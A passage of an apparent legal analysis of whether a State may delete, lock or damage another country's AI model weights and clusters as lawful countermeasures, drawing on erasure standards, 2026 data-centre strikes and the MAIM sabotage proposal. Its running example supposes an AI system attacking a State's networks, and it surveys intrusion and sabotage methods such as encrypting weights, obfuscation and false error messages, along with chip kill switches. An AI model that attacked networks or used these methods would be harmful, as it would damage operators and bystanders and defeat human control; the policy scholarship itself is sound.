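Even if the company recorded both, the second run would usually drift from the first. Thousands of chips each calculate part of every adjustment to the weights, and the software adds up the parts. Computers round after each addition, so the total can differ in its last digits if the parts arrive in a different order. These small differences grow over a long run. In the later stages, the model also learns from its own answers, which the software picks partly at random, and one different answer changes what the model learns next.

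A company could in principle avoid all this by fixing every random choice and the order of every addition, and by using identical chips and software. Training would be slower, and the company would need to plan for it before the first run.

The second model would probably do about as well on standard tests, but it could make different mistakes and respond differently to unusual requests, which customers may notice. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that some users find a particular model especially useful even when newer ones are more capable. In a dispute between A and B, experts who test the second model also cannot be sure that the first would have behaved the same way.

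### Why copies are hard to count

The finished weights and the checkpoint each fit on one large disk drive, and storing them costs very little compared with training. Copying does not change the original file, so nobody can tell from the file how many copies exist. Access logs may help, but only if the company kept them and nobody altered them.

A company that sells access to a model normally runs many copies at once, and it may keep others as backups, with a cloud provider or at a partner's site. Engineers also make compressed versions, which A would have to find too. At half a byte per weight, the model in the example shrinks from 4 terabytes to 1 and may work almost as well.

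Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people have had access to the file, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of having kept a copy. There is then about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them has a copy. In the running example, A estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is no third copy. That estimate is therefore plausible only if very few people could access the weights.

### Secure erasure

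When a user deletes a file in the ordinary way, the computer usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so the company's engineers might recover them.

Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set out the current US standard for erasing data, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-88, Revision 2. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three levels of erasure:

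- clearing, such as overwriting everything a user can reach, which defeats simple attempts at recovery;
- purging, which defeats even advanced laboratory techniques but usually leaves the device fit for use;
- destroying, which also makes the device useless for storing data.

Overwriting is less reliable on modern flash drives than on older magnetic disks. A flash drive has spare memory that users cannot address, and it moves data around to spread the wear. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory offers the user only 900, but user data may be stored anywhere in the 1,024.

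The alternative is cryptographic erase. If a device has encrypted its data from the start, the owner can make everything on it unreadable by destroying the key, often in a fraction of a second. The encrypted data remain on the device, so this works only if every copy of the key is gone. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it where somebody has backed up the device or its keys, unless the owner is very confident about where those keys are. According to NIST's notice announcing the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the revision clarifies when an owner may use keys managed outside the device. The legal position can also depend on whether a copy of the key survives, because if A locks the weights and then destroys the only key, it has deleted the model.

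NIST wrote the standard for owners who want to keep their data from strangers, but A wants to keep the data from the owner, who will try to recover it. The draft also assumes that an organisation knows where its information is, and A does not know where the company in B keeps its information.

### Proving that no copy remains

Under the standard, an owner checks whether the erasure worked on a particular device, so A cannot use that check to rule out copies on devices it has never seen. Neither State can prove that no copy exists, although B can prove that one does by producing it.

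A digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file, helps a little because any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. If B hands over a disk, A can compare fingerprints to confirm that the disk holds the right model, but this does not show that B has no other copies. A search for exact matches would miss a compressed copy because its fingerprint would be different.

Inspections that find nothing can lower A's estimate of the chance that a hidden copy exists. If A initially estimates a 10 per cent chance that there is a third copy, and inspectors would find such a copy four times out of five, a failed search lowers the estimate to about 2 per cent. A would need B's cooperation for this, and B is least likely to cooperate while it is still refusing to stop the system.

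Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. One approach they find promising is to secure a data centre so that the weights cannot leave, and then monitor it closely. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work, since an employee may know about a copy that inspectors would not find. But the data centre has to be secured before the weights leave it. If A deletes the file first and asks about copies afterwards, A has to rely on the company's records and on what employees are willing to say.

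A future model might be designed to run only on particular chips, so that a stray copy would be useless without them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list this as an option for limiting the spread of models, but rate it as technically immature.

### Recoverability against effect

A surviving copy helps A to argue that the deletion is reversible, but it undermines any claim that the deletion is effective.

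The conflict is less severe if A needs only a short interruption. Suppose A can repair its networks in two days and the company needs three to reinstall the model from a backup. The deletion then protects A without depriving B of the model for long. But A could often interrupt the model for the same two days by flooding the cluster's connection, without relying on a backup that A has never tested.

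The conflict also eases if someone other than the company controls the surviving copy and releases it only when B complies. That person or body could be a neutral institution, B's government, or A itself if it took a copy before deleting the rest. In that case A is withholding the model, and the deletion is one step in doing so.

If only code and data survive, nobody can restore the exact model that A destroyed, but the company can train a similar and perhaps equally dangerous one in about 100 days, or sooner on a larger cluster. If an older checkpoint survives, A gains even less time, since the company may be able to run that unfinished model the same afternoon. The effectiveness of deletion is therefore not proportional to the permanent harm it causes.

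### Openly released weights

Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download can later withdraw the files, but they cannot recall copies that other people have made. Barnett and colleagues warn that once powerful weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very challenging. They say the surest safeguard is not to train the model.

If the company in B had published its model, it could download another copy within an hour of A deleting both copies on the cluster. The deletion might still interrupt the attack, because a working AI system also needs instructions, software tools and access to other computers. If A had deleted these too, the company would have to set them up again.

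Often only part of a system is public. The company might have trained a published model further on private data. Deleting the result would destroy only the extra training, which could be much cheaper to repeat than the original run but might have produced the abilities that make the system dangerous. A would do less permanent harm than by deleting a model the company had trained from scratch, and might gain just as much.

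Publication also gives B a way to defeat A's plan. If A announces that it will delete the weights on Friday, the company can publish them on Thursday. A would then be unable to delete every copy, and B would lose control of the model too, so B would find it harder to stop the damage even if it later wanted to.

### Reasons to keep a copy

State A bears the burden of proof, and the weights may be its best evidence. Independent experts could use them to run the model on an isolated machine and see whether it attacks simulated networks as it attacked A's. They could also test whether the model can operate without causing harm. If it can, B would argue that deletion took more from it than compliance would have required. If A has destroyed the only copy, neither side can run these tests, and a tribunal might well hold the missing evidence against A.

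Researchers would also want the weights, to find out why the system behaved as it did and whether similar models share the fault. Logs record what the system did but usually contain much less evidence of why. Even Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, write that anyone designing a halt should consider whether it can be reversed once safety is assured.

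In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Its reasons include the value of research on past models, customers' attachment to particular models and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's steps, which went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

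This commitment does not bind any State, and Anthropic could presumably change it. It matters here mainly because Anthropic describes preservation as a small, low-cost step, so A could hardly argue that storing 4 terabytes was too expensive. A developer with such a policy is also likely to have an archive, so A should expect a copy to survive unless A deletes the archive too.

Keeping a copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, and B may suspect that A will use the model itself. These are reasons to secure the copy, perhaps offline with a neutral institution. They justify destroying it only if nobody can keep it safe.

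### The legal tests

If deletion breaches only B's sovereignty, all four outcomes satisfy Article 49(3) on the obligation reading. On the effects reading, they differ.

If another copy survives, the company can restore exactly what it had, so the deletion does not create a situation that cannot be rectified. B might object that A cannot undo the measure itself and is relying on B's backup. This objection is strong if A only hoped that a backup existed, because Article 49(3) governs how A chooses and carries out its measure, but it is weaker if A checked beforehand and offers to pay for the reinstallation. The harm is small, so proportionality should cause little difficulty unless other people depend on the model. Article 49(1) is the greater problem, because a deletion that the company can reverse in an hour puts little pressure on B and stops the system only briefly.

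If only an older checkpoint survives, the company has to redo part of the work, and A cannot do that work for it. The deletion is therefore irreversible, although the loss is more like damage to equipment, which A could pay for, than the loss of a unique model. A can limit the loss by leaving a suitable checkpoint intact. If the model became able to attack networks only in the last fifth of its training, for example, A could delete the versions from that period and spare an earlier checkpoint. This would remove the ability and leave B a usable model. The words "as far as possible" favour this over deleting everything, but if locking the later versions would work, A would have to lock them instead.

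If only code and data survive, A needs to show that no effective reversible measure was available and that a loss of $490 million and more than three months is commensurate with its own injury. B would reply that A had only delayed the company. A delay may be enough if A can use the time to secure its networks or bring the dispute before a court, but not if the company can start again on a larger cluster and have a similar system running within two weeks.

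If nothing survives, either the company kept no backups or A deleted the code, the data and the checkpoints as well. A would find the wider deletion very hard to defend. Training data are not used to attack networks, and some may belong to people in State C. A's best argument is that the company would otherwise train the same system again, but a State cannot take countermeasures against a breach it merely expects.

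## Wiping clusters and damaging hardware

State A might attack the cluster as well as the files, because a company with a spare copy of its weights still needs machines to run them on. The severity of the harm depends on what the company in State B has to do to recover. If A erases the software, the machines still work and the company's engineers can reinstall it. If A leaves the machines unable to start, technicians have to service or replace them. If A damages chips, power supplies or cooling equipment, the company has to buy new hardware and perhaps rebuild the site. Losing any weights stored on the machines is a separate harm, which depends on whether copies survive elsewhere.

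### Aramco, Viasat and Natanz

Reinstalling software after a cyberattack took the oil company Saudi Aramco a good deal of work, at its own expense. On 15 August 2012, a malicious program erased data on about 30,000 of its office computers. Oil production ran on separate systems and continued. Aramco announced on 26 August that it had restored its main internal network services and cleaned the computers. Chris Kubecka, a security specialist who helped with the recovery, recalled in 2015 that the company bought 50,000 new hard drives, enough to push up prices for other buyers, and took five months to bring its systems fully back. The accounts may differ because a company can resume work long before it trusts its network again.

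In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat overwrote data that customers' modems needed to connect, leaving the modems unusable until somebody serviced them. Viasat reported that March that the attack had affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It found no physical damage and said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker for many customers. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although they continued to generate electricity. Similar spillover from A's operation could violate State C's rights.

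Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges themselves at Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka later argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks.

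Iran could recover quickly because it made its own centrifuges. The company in B almost certainly cannot make advanced AI chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, so losing the same proportion of its machines could delay it for much longer.

### Data centres struck in 2026

There is now much better evidence of what physical damage does to commercial computing. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October. The strikes described below show how long recovery takes, but they are not a precedent for countermeasures because they involved armed force in wars.

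Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates in March, and a third site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. The company warned that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

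Six months later, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was still replacing the infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay.

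Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, between 8 and 11 October. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) reports that two of the sites shut down completely and the third lost part of its infrastructure. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports disruption in at least six countries, and two Russian government systems, for veterinary oversight and for tracing pesticides, went into emergency mode.

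By 10 November, Yandex had restored 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex blamed the permanent loss of the other 2.84 per cent on critical damage to equipment and on customers' lack of backups on the platform. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Whether the strike was reversible for a given customer therefore depended on precautions that the attacker could not see.

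It was also hard to tell from outside what had happened to the AI hardware at the three sites, which housed Yandex's three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), based on interviews with computing specialists, reported that all three had probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke. Cleaning could take months, and replacing Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later Yandex announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but if it is right, the strikes permanently destroyed cloud customers' data and left the machines that train its AI models intact. A State that damaged a site to stop one AI system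 could easily get the same result.

### The cost of replacing a cluster

Suppose the cluster in State B has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, eight to a server. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 works out at about $2 per chip-hour, so each idle day costs the company about $4.8 million.

If A has only erased the software, engineers can reinstall it over the network, perhaps in a week. If the servers will not start, technicians have to work on 12,500 of them. At half an hour each, 50 people working eight-hour shifts would need about 16 days, assuming they did not have to wait for parts.

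Destroyed chips are far more expensive. If each one costs $40,000 to replace, including its share of the server and the network, replacing the cluster would cost $4 billion. If the building and its power and cooling systems also had to be rebuilt, that might add about $1.7 billion for a site drawing 140 megawatts, at $12 million per megawatt. These are rough figures for 2026, and the real price would depend on which chips the company chose, because it would need fewer of the newer, more powerful ones.

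Delivery may be a bigger problem than price. The whole cluster has 8 petabytes of fast memory, 80 gigabytes for each H100. Memory chips are scarce in 2026, and manufacturers have already promised much of their output to other buyers. The Insider cites an industry source who expected Yandex's equipment to take up to six months to arrive. Other market participants thought it nearly impossible to get a large number of servers before the end of the year. Yandex is an imperfect comparison because it is affected by Western sanctions, but AWS, which is not, was also still replacing equipment after six months. Large transformers, which connect a site to the grid, can take two years or more to arrive.

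| Harm to the cluster | Time to recover | Cost of new equipment | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software erased | About a week | None | $34 million |
| Servers will not start | About 16 days | Little, if no parts need replacing | $77 million |
| Chips and servers destroyed | About six months | $4 billion | $860 million |
| Building and power supply destroyed too | Two years or more | $5.7 billion | $3.5 billion or more |

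The company could reduce the idle time by renting chips elsewhere. Yandex arranged with three competitors to speed up the transfer of its customers' services, but renting 100,000 chips at short notice would be much harder. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, as saying that computing capacity is already scarce.

### Damage that money can repair

The Commission's warning that irreparable damage could amount to punishment raises the question of whether a $4 billion loss is irreparable if somebody could pay for it. International courts consider whether harm is irreparable when they decide whether to protect a party's rights before judgment. In 1927, in a dispute between Belgium and China, the Permanent Court of International Justice asked whether money or some other material restitution could make up for the harm. In 1976, its successor, the International Court of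 Justice, declined to order Turkey to stop seismic surveys in waters that Greece also claimed, partly because reparation might be able to remedy any breach of Greece's rights. The Court distinguished the surveys from activities that could physically damage the seabed.

These cases concern interim orders, so they are only an analogy. If a tribunal applied the same test to a countermeasure, damage to chips and servers would usually count as reparable. The equipment has a market price, and a new H100 does the same work as the old one. In this respect, hardware is more like the Russian reserves than a unique set of weights.

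That helps A answer the charge of punishment, but it does not make the damage reversible. After breaking the chips, A can only pay for new ones, and on Paddeu's view that is no substitute for lifting the measure. A could try to solve this by keeping 100,000 chips of its own in reserve and promising to hand them over when B complied, so that the company would not have to queue for new ones. But A would have to buy a second cluster to do this, and switching off the first would be much simpler.

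Some things in a data centre also cannot be bought again, such as the 2.84 per cent of data that Yandex's customers lost. CEOBS also warns that burning data centres may expose nearby residents to pollution that researchers hardly understand. A court could weigh land contamination when assessing proportionality, as the judges in the Danube case weighed the harm to the wetlands.

### Delay as a permanent loss

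A company that is fully reimbursed still loses the months it spent waiting for chips. But lost time alone cannot make a countermeasure irreversible, because suspending flights and freezing accounts also cause delays, which the law accepts. A six-month lock on the weights would delay the company as long as a six-month wait for chips.

Locking chips and destroying them have different effects once B complies. If B complies on day 10, A can end a lock that day. If A has destroyed the chips and replacements take 180 days, the company waits another 170 days, during which its loss serves no lawful purpose. For 100,000 chips, that is 408 million chip-hours, enough to train Grok 4 one and a half times. Only the delay after B complies should count against A, and A cannot shorten it.

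How much those 170 days matter depends on the state of the competition. A company several years behind the leaders may lose little, and it could even benefit from buying better chips at the end of the wait. A company close to the front might permanently lose customers and staff. The specialists whose views Meduza published thought Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI within weeks, but this is a weak example of permanent loss because a country can regain its place in a ranking. If one developer gained a lead that nobody could later close, a six-month delay could determine which developer it was.

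Under Paddeu's distinction, lost customers would be a consequence that A need not undo. The distinction is harder to apply if A damaged the cluster to hold back B's AI industry, because the delay would then be the measure itself. The delay would also go beyond what B owes A, since B has no duty to let its AI industry fall behind.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known proposal for sabotaging foreign AI projects, and it treats delay as valuable in itself. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

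Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a State with sole control of a superintelligence might dominate all the others, and that if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Other States would therefore disable the project before either could happen. Knowing this, no State would make an open bid for supremacy. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

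The argument requires sabotage to be easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still gain access to it.

They set out an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, such as stealing weights or spoiling a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks, including deleting code, then physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary". To keep the standoff stable, they want States to make the ladder known to each other, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish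 dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also suggest off-switches that several States control jointly.

The proposal drew considerable criticism, and Hendrycks and Khoja responded in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when their AI capabilities were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did all the research themselves, which they call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis objected that this process might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years. The strategy depends on that estimate, because a State cannot disable a project that finishes before anyone notices it.

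Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a State that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some States might carry on, but argue that the threat would still slow them down, steer them towards less risky methods and make them spend money on protection. This is a fair answer if the aim is to gain time, but it is less convincing as an account of deterrence.

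Critics also warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence (Rehman and colleagues) and of sudden advances that would catch governments by surprise (Jason Ross Arnold). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a doctrine that makes sabotage an expected response could also make a government readier to act on weak evidence, which their reply does not rule out. They answer the complaint that States have no clear red lines by saying that an intelligence recursion is one, and that some ambiguity can help to deter.

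The most important legal point Hendrycks and Khoja make is their distinction between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They describe MAIM as preemption that does not depend on retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage that comes before any breach is not a countermeasure, however mild or reversible. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of such sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war and that sabotaging it would be self-defence, which is a different legal argument with its own conditions.

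A treaty could bring some of this within the law of countermeasures. Suppose A and B had agreed not to let AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement, and B broke the agreement. A could then respond with countermeasures, but the escalation ladder would be a poor guide to which ones. It ranks measures mainly by how visible and violent they are, whereas Article 49(3) is about whether A can undo them. Quietly spoiling a training run may ruin it for good, yet this ranks below an open cyberattack that takes a data centre offline for a day without damaging anything.

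Secrecy would also cause difficulty, because B can hardly comply in order to end interference that it has not noticed or cannot connect with A's demand. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

### Applying the reversibility rule

In the running example, B has already breached its duty, so A can at least invoke countermeasures. On the obligation reading, even wrecking the cluster would satisfy Article 49(3) if it breached only B's sovereignty. The effects reading distinguishes between kinds of harm.

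Erasing the software is the easiest to defend. Suppliers can provide most of it again, so A does not have to rely on an uncertain backup, as it does with the weights. A could also copy the cluster's own settings and return them when B complies. The danger is that wiping the machines could also destroy other customers' data. Some of those customers probably have no backup, so A should wipe only the servers that run the harmful system. Even then, it would have to explain why a temporary shutdown would not have been enough.

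When servers will not start, whether the measure is reversible depends largely on who can fix them. If A can supply something that makes them work again, the measure resembles a lock on the weights. If technicians have to visit every server or fit new parts, the company has to undo the damage at its own expense. Deeks treated encryption that forced Russia to replace its servers as possibly proportionate but not reversible, and the same description fits this second case. A might justify such a measure if nothing milder would work, especially if A paid for the repairs. The loss would be a few weeks and perhaps $100 million, which a tribunal could weigh against serious damage to A's networks.

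Damage to chips or power equipment is the hardest to justify. Even if it falls short of force, A would have to show that it had no effective reversible option, which is difficult because access that lets A break a machine will often let A switch it off. A could argue that it expected to get in only once and that the company would have switched the cluster back on. That argument might cover a few chips if the company had spares and repairs took days. It would be much weaker for a whole cluster, because the company would still be waiting for new hardware months after B had done everything the law required.

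## Reversible ways of stopping or pressing an AI project

State A could withhold something it can give back, rather than destroy the weights or hardware. Examples include a shipment of chips, a bank balance, a network connection or the key to a file. Some of these measures only put pressure on State B's government. Others also stop the AI system, but usually require A to get into computers in B.

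In 2010, Rowe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, described four reversible methods for that kind of intrusion: encrypting the victim's files, scrambling them (obfuscation), withholding information, and deceiving the victim into believing its computers are faulty.

### Chips, cloud computing and services

If companies in State A make advanced chips, A can forbid them to sell to State B. This is retorsion unless an agreement entitles B to the chips. If A has promised B a shipment every quarter and withholds one, it suspends its duty to deliver, and it can reverse the measure by resuming deliveries. B may still have to wait if the manufacturer has meanwhile sold the chips to another buyer.

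An embargo works slowly because the cluster's 100,000 chips are already in B. A could also stop its engineers from maintaining the chips, but if 5 per cent failed each year and nobody replaced them, 97.5 per cent would still work after six months.

Buyers also find ways round such restrictions. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the head of Nvidia acknowledged on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with American export controls. At the same hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

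A State that withholds chips therefore also has to consider cloud computing. A provider can suspend a customer's account within minutes and restore it as quickly, but this affects only systems on the provider's own machines. In the running example, suspension would matter if the company rented extra capacity from a provider in A. State A should then order the provider to keep the company's files, since providers often delete the data in closed accounts after a while.

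The US Congress is close to tightening both kinds of restriction. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott has agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, but that none was law as of 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and also targets remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

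These bills are export policy and do not respond to a breach by China, so they do not have to meet the conditions for countermeasures. But negotiators changed the MATCH Act in a way that would suit a countermeasure well, replacing a ban on servicing certain machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. A State that used such a requirement as a countermeasure could grant permission on the day the other State complied.

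### Frozen assets

A freeze on B's money takes effect as soon as banks in A receive the order, and A can lift it without anyone's help. The freeze suspends A's duty to let B use the money. B may escape it by moving the money first, and even a successful freeze leaves the AI system running until B gives in.

Freezing the company's own accounts might work faster, because a company that cannot pay for electricity or staff may have to shut down its cluster within weeks. But A would still have to respect any rights the company itself had under an investment treaty.

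Even money may lose value before A returns it. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the account earns nothing, money frozen for two years loses nearly 6 per cent of its purchasing power. A could make up for this by paying the owner interest.

### Network connections

State A can refuse to carry the cluster's traffic on networks in its own territory. This will often be retorsion, because Article 35 of the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union lets members suspend international telecommunications if they immediately notify the others. Flooding the cluster's connection from outside is more likely to need a legal defence. A can end either measure at once, and normal traffic should resume soon after.

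Flooding was the main method in the cyberattacks on Georgia in August 2008, which coincided with Russia's invasion. Rowe considers the repairs relatively straightforward once the attacks stopped. But during the attacks the government could not use its websites to tell citizens what to do, and restoring the sites later could not make up for that.

Rowe considers flooding a broad method that risks harming bystanders. An attacker can withhold information more precisely by placing a device or program between the victim and the computers it communicates with, letting some traffic through and blocking the rest. The attacker may store the blocked traffic and deliver it later. A might use this method to keep the AI system out of A's networks while hospitals in B kept using the cluster. Rowe compares the method to a naval blockade and notes that in both cases the victim may find another route.

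Cutting the connection leaves the system running inside the cluster, where the company can keep training it. It also does not affect a copy in another country.

### Interrupting the computing

A could stop the machines, for example by shutting them down remotely. The company would then lose any work done since its last training checkpoint. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, a shutdown wastes half an hour of computing on average. For 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, that costs $100,000, plus the cost of the idle time afterwards.

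The company's engineers would try to restart the machines, so A might have to interrupt the machines repeatedly. Obfuscation would make the interruption last longer. The attacker rearranges programs or data according to a secret plan and later restores them by undoing the steps in reverse order. Rowe points out that the victim may find this harder to repair than encryption, because it cannot easily tell which parts have changed and a partial restoration could make the problem worse. This helps A keep the system offline, but it also increases the risk that the engineers will destroy something while trying to repair it.

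Deception does the least damage to files. The attacker makes the computers display false error messages and later ends the attack by revealing the truth. Deception is poorly suited to countermeasures because A normally has to notify B, and B would tell the company that the errors were false. Rowe adds that the harm may continue after the attacker reveals the truth, because victims may distrust their computers for a long time.

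### Key-held encryption

State A can encrypt the weights, leave the unreadable file in B, and keep the key. Criminals already do this to extort ransoms. If the model is running when A encrypts the stored files, the chips may still hold a readable copy in their working memory, so A might also have to interrupt the computing.

A can undo the encryption without getting back into the cluster. It can give the company the key and instructions, just as it could hand over the secret plan after obfuscation, and the company's engineers can restore the files. This matters because, as Rowe warns, an attack may become harder to reverse with time. The victim may disconnect its computers, which keeps the attacker from repairing them, or load the wrong backup and end up with programs that no longer work together.

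Rowe also names several conditions for a successful reversal. The attacker should choose a few precise targets, so that it knows what to repair and can reduce the effect if it is too large. It should be able to reverse the attack quickly once the victim gives in. Rowe thinks that if Georgia had surrendered halfway through the campaign, the cyberattacks would probably have continued for some time because the attackers had coordinated them in advance. The victim should also know who is responsible, since the attacker knows best how to undo the attack. Rowe suggests that the attacker include a cryptographic signature that only it could have added.

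Max Smeets argues that a reversible attack can coerce better because it offers relief. B has a reason to comply only if it believes that A can and will restore the model. A could unlock one small file to show that the key works. It could also give the key to a neutral third party, such as the United Nations, as Rowe proposes. B would then depend less on A's good faith, unless A had secretly kept a second key for locking the files again.

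If the key is lost, locking the weights has the same effect as deleting them. Suppose a single custodian has a 2 per cent chance of losing the key. A could instead divide it among five custodians so that any three could reconstruct it. If each independently had a 2 per cent chance of losing their part, the chance of losing the whole key would fall to about 1 in 13,000.

Restoration can also fail because the software is faulty or the encryption is interrupted. The 2017 NotPetya attack displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the victims' files. So A has to test its method beforehand, and cannot satisfy the reversibility rule just by calling its program a lock.

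Rowe asks whether reversible methods would encourage more attacks by making them less burdensome for the attacker. This risk is a reason to apply the other conditions for countermeasures strictly, even when the lock works perfectly.

### Taking the weights and holding a copy

A could copy the weights to its own storage, compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the copy was complete, delete the weights from the cluster, and send them back when B complied. The transfer would take just under an hour in each direction, and the company would need more time to reinstall the model once the weights were returned.

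The drawback is that A would have a valuable model that it could study or use. Even after A returned the file, B could not be sure that A had kept no copies, and might never regain exclusive control over the model. On the effects reading, that loss would be a lasting effect of the measure itself, because A chose to take the file out of the company's control.

Shared custody would reduce the problem. A could store an encrypted copy and give the only key to a neutral institution, so that neither A nor the institution could run the model alone. B would still have to trust that A had made no other copy first. Encrypting the file in B avoids most of this problem, so A should usually take the weights only if it has good reason to think that encrypting them there would fail.

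### Chips that need permission to run

All the measures described so far rely on tools that exist in December 2026, but expiring permissions for AI chips are still a proposal. Manufacturers would design each chip to run only with a digitally signed permission, valid for perhaps 30 days. The issuer could stop a cluster by refusing to renew its permissions, and restart it by issuing new ones.

If B had accepted the system in a treaty that required A to renew the permissions, A could stop renewing them as a countermeasure and resume later, without anyone breaking into the cluster. This would fit Article 49 better than almost any intrusion.

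The length of each permission would affect how well this method worked. If 30-day permissions expired evenly over the month, only a third of the chips would stop within 10 days. One-day permissions would stop the whole cluster within a day, but they would also stop every lawful user if the issuer's computers failed for longer than that. The 100,000 chips already in B would be unaffected unless somebody could add the feature to them. A hostile State or criminal who gained control of the issuing system could extort the chips' owners.

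American legislation has moved away from this idea. In 2025 Congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act followed on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after further study.

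*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of checking whether somebody had illegally diverted an exported chip. The permitted methods include on-site audits, statements from trusted companies and location signals. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that would disable a chip outside an approved area, or physical changes for location checks. But it would require later assessments of ways to prevent unauthorised use, and would allow the department to require improved mechanisms. The Chip Security Act is the third of the bills that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill, and Faisal describes its main requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

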